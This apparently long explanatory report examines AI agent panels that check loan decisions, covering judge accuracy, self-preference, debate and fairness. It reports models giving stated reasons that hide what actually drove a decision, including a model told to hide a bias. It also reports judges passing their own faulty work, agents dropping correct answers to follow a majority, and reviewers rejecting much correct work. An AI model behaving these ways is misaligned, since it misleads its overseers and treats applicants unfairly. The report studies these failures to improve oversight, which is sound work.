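Majority voting helped somewhat. The researchers used the judges' verdicts to estimate how much of a model's feedback was valid. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points, and the majority of all 14 was off by at most 14.8, or 4.8 after the researchers repaired missing and badly formatted verdicts. But the majority still caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item whenever at least four judges objected raised this to 30.9% and cut the largest error to 2.8 points, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro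 caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the most of any single judge, but it also rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback.

Some newer tests show the opposite fault, with models rejecting correct work. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes RTLReview-Bench, in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty circuit designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected 2% to 59% of the correct ones. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. Its verdicts imply that it caught 97% of the wrong answers but rejected 15% of the correct ones, sometimes for lacking detail.

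Some judges are still lenient, however. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026) tests whether judges can tell if code reproduces a chart properly. In that test, the open model LLaVA-Critic-R1 accepted 98.1% of good charts but rejected only 9.4% of bad ones. The last column below applies each result to the lender, 10% of whose decisions are faulty.

| Test | Faults caught | Sound work rejected | Faulty decisions left |
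|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, most judges | under 25% | under 4% | over 7.5% |
| Jain and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.5% | 16.2% | 4.7% |
| *ChartJudgeBench*, LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 9.4% | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| RTLReview-Bench, all but one model | at least 96.5% | 2% to 59% | at most 0.4% |
| *Beyond Case Law* | 97% | 15% | 0.3% |

None of these tests involved loans, and their results vary too widely to give a likely figure for lending. The kind of fault seems to matter. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an agent operating a computer has finished its task. They wrongly accepted three times as often as they wrongly rejected, and the strongest judges about twice as often. Two thirds of all their errors were acceptances of an unfinished task. It may be easier to spot a mistake in what is there than to notice that something is missing, which would be a problem for a lender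 concerned about missing documents.

To measure how well the reviewing agent detects missing evidence, a lender can take old files with sound explanations, remove the tax return from half of them, and count how many gaps the agent finds and how many intact files it flags.

### A preference for familiar text

Reviewers also tend to favour text written by themselves or closely related models. A strong model may be right to rank its own work first, so the cleanest test compares how different judges rank the same text. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from four developers answer 620 questions from doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, at 2.94 positions, but all eight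 models favoured their own answers.

The judges showed this preference without seeing any authors' names, so hiding the names would not remove it. When Ansari and colleagues revealed them, the preference shrank slightly. The judges were probably responding to style or to habits of reasoning. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows that each judge differs from its peers but not which of them is right.

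Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used only criteria that software could check, so they could compare each judge's verdicts with the right answers. The judges gave a yes-or-no verdict on one criterion at a time, much as a claim-by-claim reviewer does. On programming problems, when code had failed a test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to say it had passed if the code was its own than if an unrelated model had written it. For GPT-5 the ratio was 20. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so this ratio probably compares a low error rate with a tiny one.

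Judging one criterion at a time did not remove the judges' bias towards their own output. In a separate test on following instructions, the bias was slightly stronger when they saw single criteria than when they saw the whole list. A committee of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

Models differ in whether they favour their own output. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that 8 of 20 models favoured their own text, 9 marked it down and 3 were close to neutral. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain payment risks for different kinds of merchant and to grade one another on a ten-point scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored themselves more than 0.7 points above their peers' average, whereas GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored themselves about 0.3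 below. Twenty-six payment specialists gave marks that were on average 0.46 points lower than the models' marks, so the two models that scored themselves below their peers' average were closest to the specialists.

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the preference. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Terra marked harshly and gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, yet it ranked them 2.2 places higher. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that a judge may pass its own wrong answer because the question is hard. Self-preference is the extra leniency a judge shows its own wrong answer compared with a similar wrong answer from another model.

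For a lender, the sensible precaution is to choose a reviewer from a different family than the model that drafts the decisions, but this doesn't prevent a model from favoring its own writing in text the applicant supplies. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models preferred résumés they had written over equivalent ones by people, and that larger models did so more strongly. An applicant whose covering letter was written by the lender's own model might gain an advantage unrelated to credit.

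### What documents and calculations add

A second model's training text doesn't show whether the Hughes file contains a tax return, so without the file, the model's opinion is another guess. Searching the file answers that question, and a calculation shows whether $2,900 is more than 36% of $7,667.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured how access to the documents affects a judge's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items it catches and the share of sound items it passes. Guessing scores 0.5. Without the documents, three grades of judge scored 0.575, 0.565 and 0.587, so using a stronger model hardly helped. The worst judge with the documents scored 0.775.

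Formal calculation can also help check financial claims. *VeriFin* (2026) combines a language model with explicit symbolic reasoning. In one comparison, a model acting as judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones, so about a third of the answers it accepted were wrong. VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones. It accepted no wrong answers in any of 12 settings, although in one of them the ordinary judge accepted only one.

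Even when a checking agent has the evidence, it can misjudge what that evidence supports. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work in which judges checking citations accepted claims that the cited passage did not support. It also warns that a judge can flag the right item for the wrong reason, which would send a loan officer looking for the wrong problem.

Two checkers can disagree widely about the same claims. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran a specialised claim checker and a general model on 2,000 claims produced by Reddit's AI search. The specialised checker flagged 28.8% as unsupported and the general model flagged 11.0%. Both flagged 8.7% of the claims, and at least one flagged 31.1%. Both had their highest rate in finance. Without verified answers, nobody can tell whether the specialised checker flags too many claims or the general model misses too many.

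Nor does checking claims against the file protect a lender from a forged document.

### When the stated reasons are not the cause

Even a perfect check of the written reasons can miss why the model decided as it did.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models mention the attributes that influence their decisions on hiring, university admissions and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Software made two versions of each application that differed in one attribute, such as gender or religion. When a model's decision changed between versions, the researchers checked whether its reasoning cited that attribute. They counted an influence as unmentioned if at most 30% of the responses in those cases cited it.

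Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants with a majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it refused the applicant and as outweighed by good credit when it approved them. A reviewer that checked each claim against the file would find the ratio there both times and pass both explanations.

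The unmentioned influences on loan decisions were small, between 1.5 and 6 points. A model wrote the altered applications, so some pairs may differ in more than the intended attribute. QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason at length, had as many unmentioned influences on loan decisions as a related model without that training. Reasoning may still reduce the influences themselves. Arcuschin and colleagues found shifts of 3 to 5 points on résumés for which Karvonen and Marks had found shifts of 6 to 12 points in 2025. They cite Karvonen and Marks's finding that written reasoning makes such biases smaller.

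The mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues shows which of these faults a reviewer could catch. If a model cites credit history and the file has no credit information, the reviewer can reject the claim by checking the file. But Llama 3.1 8B also cited collateral, the value of the property relative to the loan, in 39.7% of refusals for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 25.4% for the matched White ones. The applications were identical except for the neighbourhood, so the loan-to-value ratios were the same. A reviewer would find that ratio in the file and could accept collateral as a reason, missing the effect of the neighbourhood.

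Telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the neighbourhood made its reasons worse in one respect. It began to cite credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods in 10 of 15 comparisons, a difference it had not shown before.

Newer models may be less easily swayed. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) changed demographic cues in CVs and found no significant shift in the scores or rankings that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol gave. But running the same CVs again changed the shortlists about as much as, or more than, changing the cues did, and that noise could hide a small bias.

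Comparing altered copies of a file, as in the name-swap test, can find an influence that the explanation omits. To test their method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply a particular bias without mentioning it in its reasoning. The comparison exposed the bias in 34 of 40 cases.

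## Letting the agents discuss before they decide

A reviewer may be wrong to reject an agent's reasons, and the agent may have a good reply. In a debate, the agents read one another's work and answer again before the votes are counted.

### From first answers to a final vote

Each agent first reads the file alone and gives a decision with reasons. Software then copies the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer. The agents may repeat this exchange several times, and the majority answer in the last round becomes the panel's decision.

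Suppose three agents read the Hughes file. Two approve the loan, and the third refuses because it noticed the $600 car payment that puts Hughes's debts over the limit. After they discuss the case, the first two might check the bank statements, find the payment and switch to refusal, or the third might see two approvals and switch to approval. Either way the vote is 3–0, and a lender that sees only the final count can't tell whether agents changed their votes because of the evidence or to match the majority.

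### The claim of 2023

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) ran three copies of GPT-3.5 through two rounds of debate and reported large gains. Many later studies use their procedure.

| Task | One agent | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| School mathematics | 77.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
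| Multiple-choice exams | 63.9% | not tested | 71.1% |
| Facts in biographies | 66.0% | not tested | 73.8% |

In the proposed mechanism, each agent checks the others' reasoning and uses it to refine its own. Copies of a model tend to give different answers about facts the model is unsure of, and in a debate they correct these facts or leave them out. When every copy agreed on a fact, it was very hard to persuade an agent otherwise. In some mathematics problems, all three agents started with wrong answers and still finished with the right one, which a vote on their first answers could not have produced.

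The evidence was weaker than it looks in the table. The four-point lead over voting in school mathematics is about the size of the stated margin of error. The exam questions had lettered options, so voting on them would have been easy. A model checked each biography against a list of true facts about the person, so invented claims unrelated to those facts were not penalized. Du and colleagues also warned that the agents sometimes settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

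### Voting without the discussion

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with a simple majority vote. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, ranging from arithmetic to medicine and formal logic. The researchers took a majority vote on the first answers, then let the agents discuss for two, three or five rounds. In some debates every agent read all the others' answers, in some it read only a few, and in some a central agent merged the answers.

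With Qwen2.5-7B, voting on the agents' first answers averaged 76.9% accuracy, compared with 72.1% for a single agent and 73.8% for the best form of debate. More rounds of debate lowered accuracy, which fell to 70.5% after five rounds when every agent read all the others' answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, the vote reached 72.4% and the best form of debate 69.9%.

Much of Qwen's gap comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debates scored between 43% and 84%. Without arithmetic, Qwen's best debate and its vote are effectively tied, averaging 73.4% and 73.2%, while Llama's vote still leads by about two points. These results give little reason to add discussion, though they don't show that it always does harm. They also reverse the arithmetic result from 2023, when debate beat voting by almost 13 points, so the model evidently matters a great deal.

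### Why counting votes twice adds nothing

Choi and colleagues explain the tie with a theorem. In their model, an agent holds a weight of belief in each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After reading other agents' answers, it adds one unit of weight to an answer for each agent that gave it.

Let A be the agent's total weight and p the share on the correct answer, so that the correct answer has weight pA. The agent now reads n answers. If the agents that gave them are on average as likely to be right as it is, it can expect np of them to be correct. Its expected new share is

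$$\frac{pA+np}{A+n}=\frac{p(A+n)}{A+n}=p$$

An agent with weight 8 on refusing the Hughes loan and 2 on approving it has p = 0.8. If it reads five answers, it can expect four refusals and one approval, which would bring the weights to 12 and 3 and leave p at 0.8. In a particular debate it might read five refusals or only two, so its belief moves, but on average it is no more likely to be right. Its belief is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.

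The result depends heavily on how the agents update. In the model, agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so the theorem rules out only a gain from counting the same opinions again. It doesn't cover an agent that learns of the car payment, opens the bank statement and finds it there. Still, when the researchers tracked the average accuracy of individual agents from round to round, it stayed nearly flat, so the small models they tested behaved roughly as if they were counting answers.

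The solution is to give correct answers more influence than wrong ones. In one test, the software froze an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, and average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%. A lender couldn't use this method because it requires knowing the correct answers in advance. Two versions that a lender could use treated the majority's answer as correct. In one, agents in the majority kept their answers. In the other, each agent adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both did better than ordinary debate, but the best result was 76.3%, slightly below the plain vote.

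### How many answers would have changed anyway

An agent that changes its answer during a debate might have changed it even without hearing from the other agents. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* by asking the same agents to reconsider alone.

In one study, five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions and disagreed on about a fifth of them. The researchers followed the agents' 5,200 answers to 1,040 of the disputed questions. Each agent answered again from the same starting point under three separate conditions: after reconsidering privately, after seeing the other agents' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

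Agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered them in private. Of the answers they kept, they switched 29.3% to another agent's answer when they could see what the others had chosen. Of those 960 switches, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

When at least one other agent had the right answer, wrong agents adopted it about 33% of the time. Right agents adopted a wrong answer less often, about 24% of the time. Both figures are adjusted for how many other agents supported the agent's first answer. But among agents that started wrong and whose private answers stayed wrong, 49% were on panels where no other agent was right. Errors that models share before any contact therefore limit debate as much as they limit voting, because discussion can't supply a correction that no agent on the panel has.

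The last column of the table below counts tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, which largely determine the cost.

| Condition | Individual answers right, disputed questions | Majority right, all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 36.88% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Private reconsideration | 42.17% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Seeing others' answers | 44.48% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
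| Seeing answers and reasoning | 45.87% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Full discussion made individual agents more accurate than private reconsideration did, but the majority was right equally often. On 107 questions the majority was right only after discussion, and on another 107 it was right only after private reconsideration. Discussion used 57% more tokens.

The 37% figure depends on the model and the wording of the request. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. In a side test, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. The main experiment used copies of one model and a single exchange, so a panel of different models might gain more from discussion. A lender can find out by comparing debate with private reconsideration on its own files. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell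 whether the debate caused any improvement.

### Right answers given up

Mixing models does not reliably help. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and tested each on three sets of questions. Discussion lowered the majority's accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons. The largest loss was on exam questions, where a team of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40% to 28%. The largest gain on the same questions was 5.6 points, for the team with one of each model. With 100 questions per run, many of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but agents changed from right to wrong answers more often than from wrong to right. They gave up right answers most often when no other agent shared them.

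*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) reports more severe harm when ten copies of a small model discussed difficult problems over three rounds. On hard arithmetic word problems, Ministral agents abandoned correct answers 70% of the time after reading the others' responses. The team's accuracy was 20.7%, compared with 48.3% when the same agents corrected their own work privately. Qwen2.5-7B did better after reading solutions to unrelated problems (63.2%) than after reading solutions to the same problem (58.8%). One reason may be that the software cut each agent's reasoning to 140 tokens before passing it on, which could easily remove a crucial step. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as private correction and was never significantly more accurate.

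Agents that change their answers during a discussion may have been persuaded, or may just be going along with the others. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) used another model to rate how far each reply merely echoed the other agents. The rating had a correlation of 0.90 with how often agents gave up correct answers. Part of that correlation is built in, because the rating model was instructed to treat a change of answer without independent reasoning as a sign of echoing.

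Experiments with scripted agents separate the two better. Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead and showed it one wrong answer from another agent. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when it was given alone and 87% of the time when it came with a plausible false explanation. Adding an explanation raised the rate from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. Reasons therefore have an effect even when they are false. This is a problem for a panel meant to catch hallucinations, since an agent that has invented a tax return will usually also supply a fluent explanation.

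A majority can also sway a model without giving reasons. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), twelve open models each faced seven participants who all gave the same wrong answer without reasons. The models adopted that answer over their own judgement in 13.3% of trials, and in 6.7% when they reasoned before answering. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested models on factual questions they had first answered correctly. When three agents agreed on a wrong answer, Qwen3.5-4B gave in 8% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 90% of the time. Llama was given a different prompt format, which may explain part of the gap.

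### Where discussion did help

The clearest success for debate comes from logic puzzles. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles in which each player always lies, always tells the truth, or may do either, and the agents must work out each player's role. Three agents of mixed ability each assigned all the roles independently, then discussed the players one at a time. Their majority answer was correct on 17.3% of the four-player puzzles before discussion and 69.3% afterwards. With eight players, the figure rose from 3.3% to 36.0%.

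Part of this gain may come from going through the players one by one, which gives each agent many more chances to reason, rather than from exchanging arguments. The comparison didn't test this, because no agent worked through those steps alone. The design also allowed a stronger model to break ties, but tie-breaking can't explain the whole gain, because individual agents improved too, from 35.3% to 77.1% on the smallest puzzles.

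These puzzles suit discussion because an agent can test a proposed solution against the players' statements. An objection that is hard to think of may be easy to check once somebody has made it. In the Hughes file, for example, any agent can look up the car payment after the third agent has pointed it out. But when the agents discuss whether her job is secure enough for a thirty-year loan, each has little evidence beyond the others' opinions.

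The models' ability mattered more than most features of the debate. When the majority was wrong at the start of a round, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from the majority's answer to the right one 34.4% of the time. In one team, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time. Showing the agents one another's confidence or changing the order of discussion had no significant effect. Moderate initial disagreement was associated with better final answers.

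Giving copies of one model different roles may also help on some questions. In one experiment by Choi and colleagues, agents playing a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer scored 84.2% on medical questions after two rounds of discussion, compared with 82.4% for a vote on their first answers. On school mathematics, a similar team did worse after discussion.

### What a unanimous vote is worth after a discussion

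For cross-checking, the loss of independence may matter more than the small changes in accuracy. Even if the agents' errors are independent at first, they no longer are once the agents have read one another's answers.

Suppose again that three independent agents are each right on 80% of loan files, and that the outvoted agent always joins the majority after a discussion. The panel makes the same decisions as before and is still right on 89.6% of files, but every vote is now 3–0.

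| | First votes | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Files with a 3–0 vote | 52% | 100% |
| Accuracy of a 3–0 vote | 98.5% | 89.6% |
| Files with a 2–1 vote | 48% | 0% |

By the formula for the effective number of votes, the three votes now count as one. A lender that still treated a 3–0 vote as independent agreement would expect one mistake in 65 files and get about one in ten. It would also lose the split votes that could have sent doubtful files to a loan officer.

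Real agents don't always join the majority, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's study, ten Qwen agents answered hard exam questions. On average, 90.1% of them backed the most common answer after discussion, compared with 81.7% after private correction, but the panel's accuracy was lower after discussion, at 60.7% compared with 66.7%.

Some of that agreement may be superficial. Ni and Zou asked models for facts such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. To answer, a model has to work out that the country is Spain, which the discussion never names. Three scripted agents answer "Rome". Ni and Zou examined the model's internal activity just before it also answered "Rome", and found that it still represented the country behind its original answer more strongly than an unrelated one. The effect was clear in three of four models, and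 appeared in all four when the agent could no longer see its own first answer. Ni and Zou do not call this a belief, but it suggests that an agent can repeat the majority's answer while still computing the premise that led it to a different one.

### Remedies

As with a single reviewer, the simplest protection is to record each agent's vote before any discussion and measure agreement from those votes. The comparisons above suggest that these first votes are usually about as accurate as the final ones, and they preserve any initial disagreement. The lender can still let the agents discuss the case afterwards and ignore any change of vote that isn't supported by a new fact.

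Hiding who gave which answer also helps. Agents in a debate normally see labels showing which answer is their own. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) removed these labels. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and test, the labels had shifted agents towards the other agent's answer, even though the agents were copies of one model and had no reason to trust another above themselves. On medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B sided with the other agent in 80% of disagreements when it saw the labels and 51% when it did not. Without labels, it abandoned correct answers 64.3% less often, but corrected wrong ones only 14.9% less often.

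The discussion should probably omit vendor names too. When Soffer and colleagues told a model that the seven wrong participants belonged to its own group, it followed them in 16.7% of trials, compared with 7.6% when they belonged to another group. Even a meaningless division into "blue" and "green" had this effect. A model that discounts outsiders would presumably do so even when they are right, so its resistance to the other group isn't evidence of better checking.

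When Ni and Zou replaced Qwen3.5-4B's own answer with a note that it had submitted one, the model gave in 89% of the time instead of 8%. An anonymous debate should therefore still show each agent its first answer among the others, without marking which one is its own.

Limiting how many other agents each agent can read has helped less. When Bertalanič and Fortuna let Qwen agents read answers from two others instead of nine, the rate at which they adopted the group's most common answer fell only from 73.4% to 69.4% in arithmetic and from 85.5% to 77.2% on the exam questions. Accuracy never rose above that of private correction, but reading fewer answers does use fewer tokens.

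A single dissenter is an unreliable safeguard. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites work by Kumarappan and Mujoo in which one correct dissenter sharply reduced how often agents gave in. Soffer and colleagues found that a correct ally from the majority's own group made almost no difference, and one from the opposing group could make matters worse. Hao and colleagues controlled which answers GPT-4o saw from four other agents and found that one correct answer helped a little. The model's accuracy was 5.6% when all four agents were wrong, 14.0% when one was right, and 61.2% when two were. A lender that appoints one sceptic to a panel of five should not expect that agent to persuade the other four.

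Telling agents how to behave in a discussion has had mixed results. Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would score points only for correct answers, but the agents abandoned correct answers about as often as before, and sometimes more often. Du and colleagues found that a prompt that made agents more stubborn led to slower but better agreement. Yao and colleagues gave agents personalities on a scale from agreeable to argumentative. Pairs of very agreeable agents did badly, and pairs with mixed personalities often did best, but for two copies of Qwen3-32B the best combination beat the ordinary prompt by only about a quarter of a point on common-sense questions.

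A separate judge helped those pairs more. When Qwen3-32B chose between the two debaters' answers, accuracy on the same questions rose from 83.6% to 86.7%. A single agent scored 85.5%, so much of this gain only recovered accuracy lost in the debate. The judge improved accuracy less in teams of three.

Telling agents to think independently can prevent corrections as well as mistakes. Hao and colleagues predicted which agents were most likely to adopt another's answer and gave the top fifth a prompt that encouraged independence. Those agents switched from right answers to wrong ones less often, by 1.4 percentage points, but they also corrected wrong answers less often, by 2.1 points, and accuracy did not detectably change. The method could identify an agent that was about to switch but not whether the switch would be a mistake. For the Hughes loan, the bank statement can show whether it would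 be.

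## What a panel does to differences between groups

A lender can check a bank statement to see whether Claire Hughes has a car payment, but it can't tell from her file whether the panel would have refused the same loan to Fatima Hassan. It can find a disparity between groups only by comparing many decisions, and the result depends on what it compares.

### Four measures from one table

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and under the lender's rules 60 in each group deserve approval.

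| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Deserve approval and get it | 54 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| Deserve refusal but get approval | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| All approvals | 62 of 100 | 51 of 100 |

The approval rates are 62% and 51%, a gap of 11 percentage points.

The four-fifths ratio is the lower approval rate divided by the higher one. It comes from US hiring guidelines, under which a ratio below 0.80 suggests possible discrimination. Here it is 0.82, so the lender narrowly passes.

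Equalised odds requires the panel to approve deserving men and deserving women at the same rate, and undeserving men and undeserving women at the same rate. The panel approves 90% of the deserving men and 75% of the deserving women, a gap of 15 points. It approves 20% of the undeserving men and 15% of the undeserving women, a gap of 5 points. Some researchers add the two gaps, which gives 20 points here.

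A panel can satisfy one fairness measure and fail another. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women deserved approval, and the panel approved 90% of deserving applicants and 20% of the rest in both groups. Equalised odds would hold, but the panel would approve 62 men and 48 women, so the women's approval rate would be 0.77 times the men's.

The flip rate is the share of decisions that change when only the name on the file changes. Suppose the lender resubmits all 200 files with a name of the other sex, and 20 decisions change. The man's name gets the approval in 14 of these and the woman's in 6. The flip rate is 10%, but 12 of the flips cancel out, leaving a net effect of 8 files in 200, or 4 percentage points. The name therefore accounts for 4 of the 11 points in the approval gap, and the other 7 come from differences between the men's files and the women's.

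Some decisions would flip even if the lender sent the same file twice under the same name, and using more names makes a flip more likely. Morla and colleagues had to correct their comparison of six scores with two, and they show that decisions have the same problem. If a model randomly approves a file 10% of the time, two runs disagree 18% of the time, but six runs are not unanimous 47% of the time. A lender that tried six names and counted every file without a unanimous result would count a lot of random variation as discrimination.

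### Averaging the agents' scores

Suppose each agent scores a file from 0 to 100 and software averages the scores. An agent's leaning is the average score it gives to files with men's names minus the average it gives to the same files with women's names. The panel's leaning equals the average of its members' leanings, whether or not their errors are independent.

Averaging the agents' results in a panel offsets leanings in opposite directions but preserves a leaning they share. For example, three agents with leanings of +6, −5 and +2 points average to +1, while three with leanings of +6, +5 and +4 points average to +5.

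Averaging agents' scores also reduces noise, which can widen the gap in decisions. Suppose every agent scores men's names 2 points higher, and each score also varies at random with a standard deviation of 5 points. A borderline file scores on average 1 point above the cut-off with a man's name and 1 point below it with a woman's. A single agent approves it 58% of the time for the man and 42% for the woman. If the noise is independent, the average of three agents approves it 64% and 36% of the time. The gap on this file grows from 16 points to 27 because averaging reduces the noise that partly hid the agents' shared bias.

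The gap shrinks on files far from the cut-off, because less noise means fewer chance reversals there. If files are spread evenly around the cut-off, this balances the wider gap on the closest cases, so the panel concentrates the gap on those cases without changing its overall size.

### Counting votes instead

Majority voting does something similar to approval probabilities. Suppose three agents vote independently on identical files, and each approves with probability 0.70 under a man's name and 0.60 under a woman's. If p is the probability that one agent approves, the majority of three approves with probability

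$$M(p)=p^3+3p^2(1-p)=p^2(3-2p)$$

This gives 0.784 for the men and 0.648 for the women, so the gap widens from 10 points to 13.6.

| One agent approves (men, women) | Gap | Majority of three approves | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, 45% | 10 | 57.5%, 42.5% | 15.0 |
| 70%, 60% | 10 | 78.4%, 64.8% | 13.6 |
| 95%, 90% | 5 | 99.3%, 97.2% | 2.1 |
| 15%, 10% | 5 | 6.1%, 2.8% | 3.3 |

Voting pushes every probability away from one half and towards 0 or 1. It multiplies a small gap between groups by about 6p(1−p), the slope of the formula. The slope is greatest at p = 0.5, where voting widens the gap by half. It falls below 1 when p is under about 0.21 or over about 0.79, and there voting narrows the gap.

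In the last two rows, voting narrows the gap in percentage points but widens it as a ratio. In the last row, which resembles a job with many applicants, women's approval rate is 0.67 of men's before voting and 0.46 after it. In the third row, a single agent refuses women twice as often as men, and the panel almost four times as often. A lender that monitored only the gap in percentage points would miss both changes.

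Requiring all three approvals lowers the ratio further. If each agent approves 70% of men and 60% of women, the panel approves 34.3% of men and 21.6% of women, and the ratio falls from 0.86 to 0.63. The same agents disagree on 63% of the men's files and 72% of the women's, so if the lender escalates every split vote, a larger share of women wait for a loan officer.

These figures assume that every agent has the same approval probability, that all the files in a row are equally borderline, and that the votes are independent. The independence assumption probably matters most. If the votes on each file have a correlation of 0.5, the beta-binomial formula gives approval rates of 71.4% and 60.8%, a gap of 10.6 points. If the agents always vote alike, the gap stays at 10 points. Shared errors make voting less effective at correcting mistakes, but they also limit how far it can widen a gap between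 groups.

The starting approval rates matter even more with larger panels of independent agents. If they are 70% for men and 60% for women, both rates approach 100% as the panel grows, and the gap disappears. If they are 55% and 45%, a very large panel would approve nearly every man and refuse nearly every woman.

Opposite leanings can cancel in a majority vote, as they do in an average. Suppose one agent approves 80% of men's files and 60% of women's, another does the reverse, and a third approves 70% of both. The majority then approves men and women at the same rate. If the third agent instead has the same approval rates as the first, the majority approves 83.2% of men and 74.4% of women. This 8.8-point gap is wider than the agents' average gap of 6.7 points in men's favor, because the opposing agent is often outvoted.

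### Which way the models lean

A lender's agents may lean in the same direction even if they come from different developers. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found this in hiring, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They tested six models from four developers on résumés that differed in the race or gender the name suggested. With bare prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed little disparity. They then added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, text from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

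With those details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, even though the models were instructed not to discriminate. In every model, any gap favoured Black candidates over White candidates and women over men, so the biases in a panel of these models could not have cancelled each other out.

Morla and colleagues found a weaker effect in the same direction. Besides reporting the four small hiring effects that remained after their correction, they pooled each model's results separately for the original résumés and a later set, which gave eight comparisons. Names suggesting white men ranked last in seven of them and second to last in the other. In one test, Claude Sonnet advanced 50.0% of candidates with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names. The ratio of these rates, 0.77, was the only one below four fifths among 34 combinations of model, task and prompt.

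The result is based on 24 invented résumés and five names per group, so it could reflect something about particular names. Three of the four models also came from one developer.

In a larger study in 2025, An and colleagues tested roughly 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. Karvonen and Marks put the biases in that study at only 1% to 2%, and according to Morla and colleagues their direction varied. Morla and colleagues also cite work by Haim and colleagues in which names suggesting Black women received the least favourable advice. The shared bias found with realistic hiring prompts is therefore good evidence that models from different vendors can be biased in the same direction, but not that they always are, or that they always favour the same groups.

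There is less evidence on lending. Morla and colleagues found no consistent effect of names on lending decisions, while three of the four models in the mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues tended to disfavour minority neighbourhoods. A panel might therefore favour Black applicants when screening résumés and disadvantage them when assessing mortgage applications. A lender can't assume that a result from one task applies to the other, or that a test for bias based on names will also detect bias based on addresses.

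When all the agents are biased in the same direction, removing the bias requires changing the agents themselves. Karvonen and Marks found the patterns of internal activity that track race and gender in open models and set them to a midpoint between the groups. This usually reduced the gap between groups to under 1 point, and always to under 2.5. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a lender that rents a commercial model does not have.

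### Twenty panels that talked first

The most direct evidence on financial decisions comes from *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025). The study used ten models from five developers to form 20 panels of three different models each. Twelve panels judged whether each of 488 Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, and eight judged whether each of 763 customers of a German bank was a high credit risk. The researchers knew the right answers and compared results for men and women.

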